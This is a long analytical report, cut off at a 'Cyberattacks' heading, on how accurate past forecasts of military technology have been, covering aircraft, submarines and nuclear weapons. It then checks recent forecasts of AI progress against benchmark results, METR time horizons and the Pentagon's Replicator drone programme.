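According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), a forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon, before or after the predicted year. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by up to three years. By this rule, 38 or 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those for eleven years or more. Because the rule allows long-range forecasts a larger error in years, their lower success rate is stronger evidence that they were less accurate.

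A strict rule for dates works only on precise forecasts. In October 1945, Szilard expected a Soviet atomic bomb in about 1951. If he meant January 1951, his horizon was 63 months and the rule allows an error of about 19 months, so the Soviet test in August 1949 falls just inside the limit. If he meant July 1951, the limit is about 21 months and the forecast fails. The CIA's July 1948 estimate of mid-1953 fails easily, because it was nearly four years out and the rule allows an error of only about 18 months.

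### Kott and Perconti's 76 percent

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher hit rate for military technology. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, an army study, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by an army intelligence officer, Ralph Peters. Ten senior army scientists and technologists judged whether the forecasts had come true, and at least four of them assessed each one.

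The assessors counted a forecast as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, someone had demonstrated a complete working system, put one on sale or begun using one, even experimentally. No army had to adopt the system widely or win anything with it. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because an army may not buy a weapon until it has a war to fight, and they wanted to measure technology separately from politics. The assessors could also give partial credit.

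The same verdicts produce several different scores:

| What counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score, with partial credit | 76 percent |
| Forecasts scored at least half true | 66 of 81, or 81 percent |
| Forecasts scored more than half true | 59 of 81, or 73 percent |
| Forecasts that named a promising direction for research | 72 of 81, or 89 percent |

The last row includes things that nobody had built, as long as researchers had made significant progress and were still working on them. The third row comes from adding up figures that Kott and Perconti use in a statistical test. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, they put the accuracy of such forecasts at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". Under the rule in the third row, the accuracy is slightly below 76%.

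Their choice of forecasts probably raised the rate too. They had to leave out statements too vague to assess, but they also left out discussions of strategy. They removed qualifications, so "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available". Some of the remaining forecasts were easy. One, from Peters's 1991 novel, was that unmanned aircraft would be used as scouts, but Israel had already used them that way over Lebanon in 1982.

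The 76 percent therefore mainly measures how well the forecasts judged feasibility, with a loose deadline. It is compatible with Wise's result because Kott and Perconti left out most of the questions about effects that people in his study had answered badly. *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, was harsher on a document that did make claims about war, a plan from 2000 for keeping American military supremacy. It called the plan naive and shortsighted, but an opinion piece can't provide a comparable percentage.

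In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) argues from these results that armed forces should routinely make long-range technology forecasts. The evidence supports using such forecasts to decide what to research, but gives much less support for using them to predict whether a new weapon will change who wins.

Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors, networks and cyber weapons, scored 87 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for guns, missiles, armour and vehicles. Albright and Fye also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most. But the forecasts they scored came mostly from decades when computer chips were improving at a steady rate, so the advantage may be limited to that period.

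### One set of ten forecasts, scored twice

Suppose an officer in 1910 makes ten forecasts for 1920, and two judges score them against what actually happened. One judge checks whether any armed force was using the device regularly by 1920. The other applies Kott and Perconti's rule, which accepts a demonstration, a product for sale or an experimental use.

| Forecast for 1920 | What had happened by then | Regular use | Working example |
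|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes will scout for armies | Routine from 1914 | Yes | Yes |
| Airmen will direct artillery by radio | Routine during the war | Yes | Yes |
| Navies will locate ships by their radio signals | Routine during the war | Yes | Yes |
| Submarines will attack merchant ships | Thousands of sinkings | Yes | Yes |
| Pilotless aircraft will carry bombs | American tests in 1918 | No | Yes |
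| Radio echoes will reveal ships | Hülsmeyer's apparatus of 1904 | No | Yes |
| Bombers will be able to cross the Atlantic | One converted bomber did so in 1919 | No | Yes |
| Men on shore will steer explosive boats | A few German attacks | No | Yes |
| Rays will kill soldiers at a distance | Nothing | No | No |
| Aircraft will carry whole divisions to the front | Nothing | No | No |

The officer scores 40 percent with the first judge and 80 percent with the second. The second score also depends on judgement. The American pilotless aircraft crashed in most of its tests, so a judge who wanted a reliable weapon would fail that forecast and lower the score to 70 percent. The forecast about radio echoes passes even though the device was already six years old at the time of the forecast. If the officer had added to each forecast that the device would decide a war, he would probably have scored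 zero with either judge.

Giving half credit for partly correct forecasts has a smaller effect. In the State of AI Report's grading of its own predictions, for example, 69 forecasts score 48 percent if only full hits count and 57 percent with half credit.

### O'Hanlon's forecasts for 2000–2020

O'Hanlon's book supplied all or part of 33 of the 81 forecasts that Kott and Perconti scored. O'Hanlon also graded the book's forecasts himself. In the book, he had rated 29 types of military technology by how much he expected them to advance between 2000 and 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a few tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that the technology would do important things on the battlefield that were impossible before.

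In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) left 19 of the 29 ratings (66 percent) unchanged. He revised all eight of his "high" ratings, because seven of the technologies, including chemical sensors and nonlethal weapons, had advanced only moderately, while robotics had been revolutionary. He also revised his "moderate" ratings for radar and missiles, which had advanced more than he forecast. In a companion paper, he calls his estimates "mostly correct".

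These grades allow a comparison with a simple baseline, which most of the other studies lack. By O'Hanlon's own revised ratings, 24 of the 29 technologies advanced moderately. Someone who predicted moderate progress for every technology would have been right 83 percent of the time, more often than O'Hanlon was, but would have missed computer hardware and software, the two areas that he correctly expected to be revolutionary. A hit rate gives computers the same weight as fuel or armour, though a defence ministry would have cared much more about being right on computers.

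O'Hanlon's main argument in 2000 was that no general revolution in warfare was coming, and he thinks events supported it. He admits two important errors. He had looked at technologies one by one, so he underestimated how much small computers, combined with other equipment, would improve drones. He also failed to foresee how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them, which he thinks may be the most consequential development of the period. The 66 percent figure doesn't reflect this second error, because cyber vulnerability was not one of his 29 categories. Peters's novel and the 1996 think-tank report did forecast part of this vulnerability, in the form of computer viruses that would attack distant machines through networks.

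He may also have graded the forecasts too early. In 2018 he described drones as important but confined to niche areas, and within a few years Russia and Ukraine were using them in huge numbers along the whole front.

### Technologies that nobody predicted

Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them. A forecaster who makes three safe predictions and misses ten important developments would therefore still have a hit rate of 100 percent. They consider failing to forecast a technology as serious as making a false prediction, since a country that doesn't anticipate a weapon may first encounter it when an enemy uses it.

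This problem affects the reputation of *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 1937 report to the US government. The sociologist William Ogburn was its research director, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013). Critics often complain that the report missed atomic energy, antibiotics and jet aircraft. The complaint about atomic energy is a little unfair, since Hahn and Strassmann did not find evidence of fission until 1938. There seems to be no published count of how many of the report's predictions came true.

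The same is true of *Toward New Horizons*, a study for the US Army Air Forces by a committee led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) calls it arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. Scoring it would be hard even with a complete list of its predictions, because it also recommended research that could have made them come true.

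### Karnofsky and Luu on past futurists

Two writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the record of well-known futurists. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people's poor record at prediction was a good reason to ignore long-range forecasts about AI. He commissioned Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so the sample would not favour people known for correct predictions. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky reports that Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 percent. He thought this record looked "fine", but admitted that he had no clear benchmark for a good score.

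The programmer Dan Luu scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of notable futurists. He found that 10 percent of Patrick Dixon's predictions were right, 7 percent of Ray Kurzweil's and 3 percent of Michio Kaku's. Others on the list had made predictions too vague to score. A business associate of Kurzweil's had claimed in an article that 86 percent of Kurzweil's predictions were accurate. Luu scored the list of predictions that the article cited and found that only four of the 59 were right.

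Luu objects that Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous answers and near misses. A writer with four hits, two near misses and four failures scores 50 percent if the near misses are left out and 40 percent if they count as wrong. Luu also thinks that many of the predictions Arb marked as right were too vague to be wrong, including some that said only that something "may well" happen. Both criticisms are fair. But even after counting near misses as wrong, Luu found that the three science-fiction writers scored well above the futurists on his own list, so he and Karnofsky disagree partly because they assessed different people.

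Luu's rules were also strict. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones were in use, while Kott and Perconti's assessors could have given it partial credit. Luu also excluded predictions containing "may", which keeps out empty claims but removes some of the more cautious forecasts.

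Judges can disagree even when they use the same scale. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked an AI model to find the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles and score them on Arb's scale of right, ambiguous and wrong. The model found 15 predictions where Arb had found 14. Ten predictions were on both lists, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb.

Luu thinks that good forecasters know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes. His examples include Microsoft executives who foresaw the web's importance in the 1990s. This appears to contradict Wise, who found that expertise in a field made no difference. But Luu chose his good forecasters from memory, knowing that they had been right, and he acknowledges that this could bias the result. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who also had excellent information, said the iPhone had "no chance" of winning significant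 market share.

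## Errors that appear in more than one technology

Individual cases are better than scores for showing how forecasters went wrong, since scores mostly show only how often they did. The table gives examples of eight errors across the four technologies and names someone who avoided each error. A dash means there is no clear example.

| Error | Aircraft | Radio | Submarines | Nuclear weapons | Who avoided it |
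|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a direct effect as a strategic effect | Douhet expected wrecked city centres to bring surrender | — | Holtzendorff expected sunken tonnage to bring surrender | Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union manageable | The Joint Board, which accepted that bombs could sink a battleship but not that battleships were obsolete |
| Leaving out adaptation | Grahame-White and Harper thought armies could hide nothing from aircraft | Crookes thought eavesdroppers would give up | Jellicoe expected the losses of April 1917 to continue | Groves relied on Soviet industry staying short of ore | Helfferich, on British rationing and spare ships |
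| Multiplying a number from a tiny sample | The Air Staff based its casualty rate on sixteen raids | — | German experts treated one American wheat harvest as normal | Frisch and Peierls put a guess into a formula that cubed its error | Watson-Watt and Wilkins, who tested their calculation on a real bomber |
| Assuming a rival must follow one's own timetable | — | — | Holtzendorff needed Britain to give in before Germany was exhausted, and forecast that it would | The CIA thought the Soviets could not work faster than the Americans had | The Franck Report, which gave other countries three or four years |
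| Fitting the new tool to an old role | American war gamers did not expect carriers to replace battleships | Inventors wanted a private telegraph and overlooked broadcasting | Most large navies wanted scouts | Armies bought atomic shells that nobody has fired in battle | Fisher, on attacks against merchant ships |
| Assuming norms will hold | — | — | Penrose-Fitzgerald thought no civilised nation would torpedo merchant ships | — | Fisher again |
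| Missing side effects | British officials hardly prepared for homeless survivors | Navies underestimated interception | Almost nobody foresaw how many patrol vessels Britain would need | — | Frisch and Peierls, who warned of radioactive dust |
| Expecting the weapon to end war | Dickson expected only shorter wars | Tesla expected permanent peace | — | Brodie thought armed forces would have almost no use except to prevent war | The Franck Report, which expected an arms race |

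Only two errors appear with all four technologies: leaving out adaptation and fitting the new technology to an old role. The table shows that people made these mistakes but not how often, because anyone with hundreds of forecasts to choose from can find examples for most of the cells.

### Assumptions that sometimes work

Forecasters often do well to start by asking which existing roles a new technology could fill, as those who expected aeroplanes to take over the work of balloons did. They go wrong when they assume that those roles will remain the main ones, as most navies did with submarines.

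The CIA's use of the American timetable was also reasonable. The analysts' mistake was to treat the result as a lower limit.

Errors about norms are harder to judge because the examples are mixed. The historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman studied about 150 years of predictions in his 2017 book *The Future of War*. According to a review by Military History and Heritage Victoria, the book shows that forecasters were wrong less about engineering than about moral and political limits that nobody had imagined anyone would cross. The review's example is the admirals who dismissed Conan Doyle's submarine story, but Admiral Domvile also had a practical objection, since he doubted that the boats could stay at sea long enough. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, because governments since 1945 have so far kept to a limit that C. P. Snow expected them to break.

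### How quickly the other side adapts

According to *What we got wrong*, an analysis from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), Freedman also finds that most writing on technology and war underestimates an opponent's capacity to adapt. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, discusses an extreme form of this error: the belief that one new weapon will give a permanent advantage. The weapons physicist Herbert York called this the "fallacy of the last move".

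Lin's main example is the American decision in the early 1970s to put several warheads, each with its own target, on a single missile. Officials assumed that the United States would keep its lead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon put several warheads on its own missiles, which were larger and could carry more of them.

A simplified calculation shows why this left both countries less safe. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires all 1,000 missiles destroys only 500 silos. With ten warheads per missile, 200 missiles can destroy all 1,000 silos. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

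Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College goes further, arguing in *Innovation and Adaptation in War* that armed forces copy and counter new technology so fast that the benefit of having it first soon disappears (summarised in The Signal, 2025). Freedman similarly argues that in a war that begins with a surprise attack, the side that can absorb the first blow and draw out the war usually does better than the side that relies on striking first (described by Schake in *Book Review Roundtable*).

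Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who worked for the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, disagree in the same roundtable. They say that clearly superior technology has brought decisive victory over the past 150 years, and cite the defeat of Iraq in 1991. They blame the stalemates in Korea and Vietnam on American leaders who would not use everything they had. But that explanation weakens their case considerably, because a forecast of strategic effect has to include what leaders will be willing to use.

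Part of the disagreement may be about time. The ground war of 1991 lasted 100 hours, which gave Iraq almost no time to adapt. Britain had months in 1917, and insurgents in Iraq had years after the American invasion of 2003. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both how fast the weapon will work and how fast the enemy can respond. Holtzendorff tried to do this but badly underestimated how fast Britain could respond.

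### Whether the errors have a direction

The cases only partly fit the common claim that experts underestimate what will work and how soon, and then overestimate how decisive it will be.

| Question | Expected too little, or too late | Expected too much, or too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Sutherland on aeroplanes, Wells on submarines, Leahy on the atomic bomb | Marconi on sending power without wires |
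| Timing | Groves and the CIA on the Soviet bomb | The MAUD committee on the first bomb, Grahame-White and Harper on carrying troops |
| Direct effect | Oppenheimer on deaths from an atomic bomb | The Air Staff on air-raid casualties |
| Strategic effect | Pre-war navies on interception, the British naval staff of 1937 on submarines | Douhet, Holtzendorff, Scott, Dickson |

Forecasters predicted some developments too early and others too late. Fye and colleagues found the same in a much larger set of forecasts, and Wise found sceptics no more accurate than enthusiasts. Danzig (2011) argues in *Driving in the Dark* that predicting when something will happen is harder than predicting what will happen. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, but bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated.

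Slow promotion can also delay a weapon that already works. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) summarises the political scientist Stephen Rosen's argument that major military innovation often takes decades and needs both senior officers who will protect the innovators and a career path that lets those innovators rise. A forecaster who considered only the technology would probably expect the weapon in service too soon.

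Forecasts of strategic effect more clearly tended to be overestimates. People who promoted a weapon usually thought it would decide wars, but people responsible for whatever it threatened tended to play it down. Mitchell and the American navy's General Board looked at the same bombing trials and erred in opposite directions. Percy Scott is an exception, since he had made his name with naval guns and still overestimated submarines.

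Lin prefers Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Lin thinks this happens because early forecasts concentrate on direct uses, some of which fail, while indirect uses take years to appear. In an example he borrows from Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy defence secretary, electricity became important in war through radio, radar and computers, and hardly at all as a way to electrocute enemy troops.

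Douhet's forecasts fit Amara's law quite well, if the long run includes bombers with nuclear weapons. Forecasts of the Soviet bomb don't fit it, because most forecasters underestimated Soviet progress in the short run.

Lin's own account of GPS, the satellite navigation system, doesn't fit the law well either. In the 1970s many people doubted that GPS would work or that anyone needed it, so they underestimated it from the start. The law is also hard to refute because the short run has no defined length.

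### Service interest and budgets

According to The American Interest's *The Future of War* (2017), Freedman describes the problems with past forecasts but does not really analyse them. Other writers have tried to explain the errors, and their explanations can be compared with the cases.

The most familiar explanation for these errors is the self-interest of the armed services. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of lecture notes, points out that officers, unlike doctors and lawyers, have only one possible employer. They therefore have strong reasons to want their service to be large, rich and independent. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, adds that admitting uncertainty weakens an official's claim to money and status.

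Lin distinguishes managers who exaggerate on purpose from those who have convinced themselves, and says outsiders usually cannot tell them apart. Trenchard is a rare exception, because his diary contradicts what he reported about German morale. Other airmen were probably sincere. Carter's study for the US Air Force's Air University describes a "cult of the offensive", in which a service believes in attack so strongly that it stops judging its doctrine objectively.

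In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen tests organisational explanations against balance-of-power explanations, using France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. In the balance-of-power explanation, a dangerous rival gives a government good reason to correct its armed forces. British air policy supports both explanations. The Air Staff preferred bombers, as its interest in independence would suggest, but from the end of 1937 ministers worried about Germany and cost pushed it to give more priority to fighters.

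Rosen's *Winning the Next War* finds that innovation is no harder when budgets are tight than when they are generous, according to a review on the publisher's page. This casts doubt on a simple explanation based on money, but it bears only indirectly on forecasts because it concerns what the military services adopted rather than what they predicted.

People with no military service to protect also make these errors. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that population growth would starve hundreds of millions of people, and EUISS criticises him for leaving out changes in human behaviour. Holtzendorff's experts made much the same mistake about British bread. Danzig also cites an earlier study in which Tetlock asked 284 experts, few of whom had a weapon to sell, more than 27,000 questions about political and economic events. Tetlock found few signs that expertise improved their forecasts.

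### Secrecy, missing data and worst cases

Secrecy kept Helfferich from challenging the German navy's figures in public, and it kept admirals from learning how much their radio messages gave away. According to the MIT notes, rules meant to deceive an enemy also help a military service resist its own government. Their example is the US Strategic Air Command, which tried hard to keep details of its nuclear war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials.

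But secrecy can't explain why insiders such as Groves forecast badly, or why people who argued openly in newspapers before 1914 also confused direct effects with strategic ones.

A lack of wartime data could explain more of the errors. According to the MIT notes, most armed forces go for years without any reliable test of what they can do. Exercises with even two or three divisions cost so much that armies almost never hold them. A trial can show that an aeroplane flies or a torpedo runs, but not how a city's frightened residents or a besieged government will behave. If missing data were the main cause, forecasts of whether a technology would work should be more accurate than forecasts of its effects, and Wise found a gap of this kind.

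A trial of a device also gives little indication of how well people will use it. Horowitz (2020), in *Do Emerging Military Technologies Matter for International Politics?*, reports that scholars disagree about the consequences of drones and cyber weapons but tend to agree that those consequences depend on how well military organisations use them. Tanks are an earlier example. *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021) compares the British and German armies. The British formed brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help, while the Germans combined tanks with other arms. Both armies had innovated, but the British did poorly in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942.

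Missing data explains only some of these errors. Officials sometimes had the data but made little use of it, as the RAF did with surveys of its own bombing in 1918.

Some errors that look like bad prediction came from worst-case planning. British air-raid estimates, for example, described a worst case that other departments mistook for the likely outcome. Danzig describes a similar habit in the Pentagon under Robert McNamara in the 1960s, when most plans were measured against a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Planners assumed that forces ready for that war could handle any smaller one. But American armoured vehicles built to fight the Soviet army later proved vulnerable to roadside bombs in Iraq.

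Planning for the worst can explain only overestimates of the enemy. It cannot explain Trenchard's claims about his own bombers or Holtzendorff's confidence in his own submarines. Nor can it explain why the CIA in 1948 expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, since an analyst planning for the worst would have given an early date.

A lack of data is probably the best explanation for why the errors were so large. Forecasters without evidence have to guess, and their interests and fears influence whether they guess high or low. E-International Relations' *Review* of Freedman's book similarly says that predictions of war usually serve a political purpose and are as much about the present as the future. Nobody has properly tested any of this, which would require many forecasts by people with the same information but different interests.

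### Heralded weapons that failed

Aircraft, radio, submarines and nuclear weapons all worked and became important, so anyone who called one of them impossible was wrong. Looking only at successful technologies will therefore make experts seem to underestimate feasibility, even if their doubts about new technologies are usually right.

Research on military innovation has the same bias. Kuo cites a review by Adam Grissom, who found that scholars in effect count a reform as an innovation only if it made an army more effective. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the American armed forces and reported finding none. Kuo's example of the British tank brigades suggests that researchers can find such failures if they look in other countries.

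Many weapons failed too. In 1890 the US Navy commissioned the *Vesuvius*, which threw explosive shells from compressed-air guns. The guns could not swivel, so the crew had to aim by turning the whole ship, and the navy built no more ships like it. Germany's V-1 flying bomb and V-2 rocket worked, but Lin argues that the resources spent on them would have been more useful if spent on ordinary weapons.

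Lin's later examples are mostly American. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved" for a planned missile defence. The army opened one site of a successor system, Safeguard, in 1975 and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. In the 1980s Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said a shield against Soviet missiles was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions" to any problem. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars on the programme but never deployed a weapon from it.

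Two more recent projects also disappointed their supporters. Sheila Widnall, a former air force secretary, thought that a laser carried in a Boeing 747 might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The Pentagon shelved the laser in 2011. Robert Gates, while defence secretary, had said that it would need a fleet of 747s circling inside enemy airspace. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a gun that fires shells with electromagnetic force, then cancelled it in 2021. The gun's barrels wore out quickly, and it needed more power than ships could easily supply.

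Including these weapons weakens the claim that experts underestimate feasibility, because officials were too hopeful about several of them. It strengthens the claim that supporters overestimate strategic effect. But Lin chose his examples to illustrate excessive optimism, so they are no more typical than the four successes.

Four cases would be few even without this bias. If an error occurred with only half of all new weapons, four weapons drawn at random would still all show it one time in sixteen. These four are not a random sample, and they are not independent, because the same navies and some of the same people made forecasts about several of them. A fairer test would start with every weapon that a few governments funded in a given year, such as 1900 or 1930, and compare what officials expected of each with what it did.

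## Forecasts about AI that can already be checked

Forecasts about AI are easier to check than most of the older military forecasts. Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of people for numerical predictions with deadlines, and some of those deadlines have passed. Most of these predictions were about how AI systems would score on tests, and far fewer were about how AI would affect businesses, elections or armed forces.

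### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

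| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

Better language models raised all four results together, so the four mistakes were not independent. The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, the superforecasters by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

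The tournament also included baselines, which the old military forecasts lack. Both the experts and the superforecasters did much better than a group of educated members of the public. But individually they failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well when questions concern unlikely events that don't happen or quantities that change slowly, as many of these did. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Fye and colleagues had similarly found that quantitative methods did better than judgement.

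People who did better on these short-range questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

### A survey for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict how far AI would progress over the next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the answers of 421 people with what happened. Most had heard of the survey through social media or the site's newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were therefore more likely than most people to expect fast progress.

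| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
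| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4 percent | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

On the five tests, the survey's median forecast was nearly exact twice, too low twice and too high once. This is much better than the tournament's record, but the comparison is unfair because the survey's forecasts were for only a year ahead, and a new OpenAI model called o3 raised several of the starting scores while the survey was still open.

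The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the actual total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected public concern to rise much more than it did, and a prediction of no change would have been closer.

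### How long a task AI can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

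Forecasters have struggled to keep up with progress on this measure. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The forecasts are for a stricter version of the time horizon, which requires success 80 percent of the time. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

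Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had done well in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that the ordinary 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by December. She gave a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, she withdrew this forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

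Her first forecast now looks better than her correction. If METR's 27-hour figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 35 hours by the end of December, which is inside her original range. The year isn't over, and METR changed its tasks during it, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, she may have revised her forecast too much because of one very uncertain measurement, for which METR gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

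Longer-range forecasts have mostly moved towards faster progress. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, and the date by which the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. That revision doesn't prove the earlier forecast wrong, but an event has already tested a different one. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's AI. The *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. If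 the experts' 60 percent is spread evenly over the years to 2040, it implies only about an 8 percent chance of success by November 2026.

Progress has been just as fast on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. The best score was 8 percent when Phan and colleagues published the test in January 2025. By November 2026, the best score was 74.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, although the model that achieved it could use tools.

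AI did less well on METR's tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful.

Forecasts based on checkable tasks can therefore look too cautious or too bold, depending on the evidence used to check them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI speeding up its own development. Its authors now think they were too cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from a METR estimate that AI's acceleration of progress at Anthropic is about five months ahead of the scenario. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the same scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the tasks AI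 completes with 80 percent success are more than 100 times longer in the scenario than in the companies' own work.

Neither comparison is conclusive. METR estimated that Anthropic was working at twice its historical pace, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic made METR redact much of the evidence. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two. He also acknowledges an objection that some tasks in his data may have been impossible.

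### Replicator and the drones in Ukraine

The clearest military forecast to come due is the Pentagon's August 2023 promise to give American forces autonomous drones cheap enough to lose, under a programme called Replicator. The Belfer Center gives the target as "multiple thousands" within 24 months. A year after the announcement, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said production was on track, according to Responsible Statecraft.

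The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* cites a former official who said that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones by the summer of 2025. The exact number is secret. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T. S. Allen, who directed the programme until early that summer, said his team had delivered hundreds and had "thousands more on contract". Maher (2025) used the same figures under a much more favourable headline, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. According to The Washington Times (2025), supporters say the programme succeeded in changing how the Pentagon buys equipment.

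The timing forecast failed because orders don't count as deliveries, though it possibly missed by only a few months. The Pentagon's own consultants counted a forecast as a success if its error was within 30 percent of its horizon, so delivery by about March 2026 would have qualified. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened because no delivery number has been published. Hicks was responsible for the programme, and officials often set ambitious deadlines to make an organisation hurry, so her target is weak evidence of what she privately expected.

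The delay seems to have had partly technical causes. Responsible Statecraft cites press reports of glitches and of difficulty getting the different systems to work together. Neither the delay nor its causes shows whether thousands of drones would deter or defeat an enemy.

Around the start of 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous attack drones, which choose their own targets, were a "logical and inevitable next step" and that he saw great potential for them in the next six months. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that software was steering some Ukrainian drones over the last stretch of their flight. This let them hit a target after jamming had cut the operator's radio link, but people still chose the target. Fedorov's words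 could mean that fully autonomous drones would be in regular use by mid-2023, which was much too early, or only that development would advance, which was right.

### Cyberattacks

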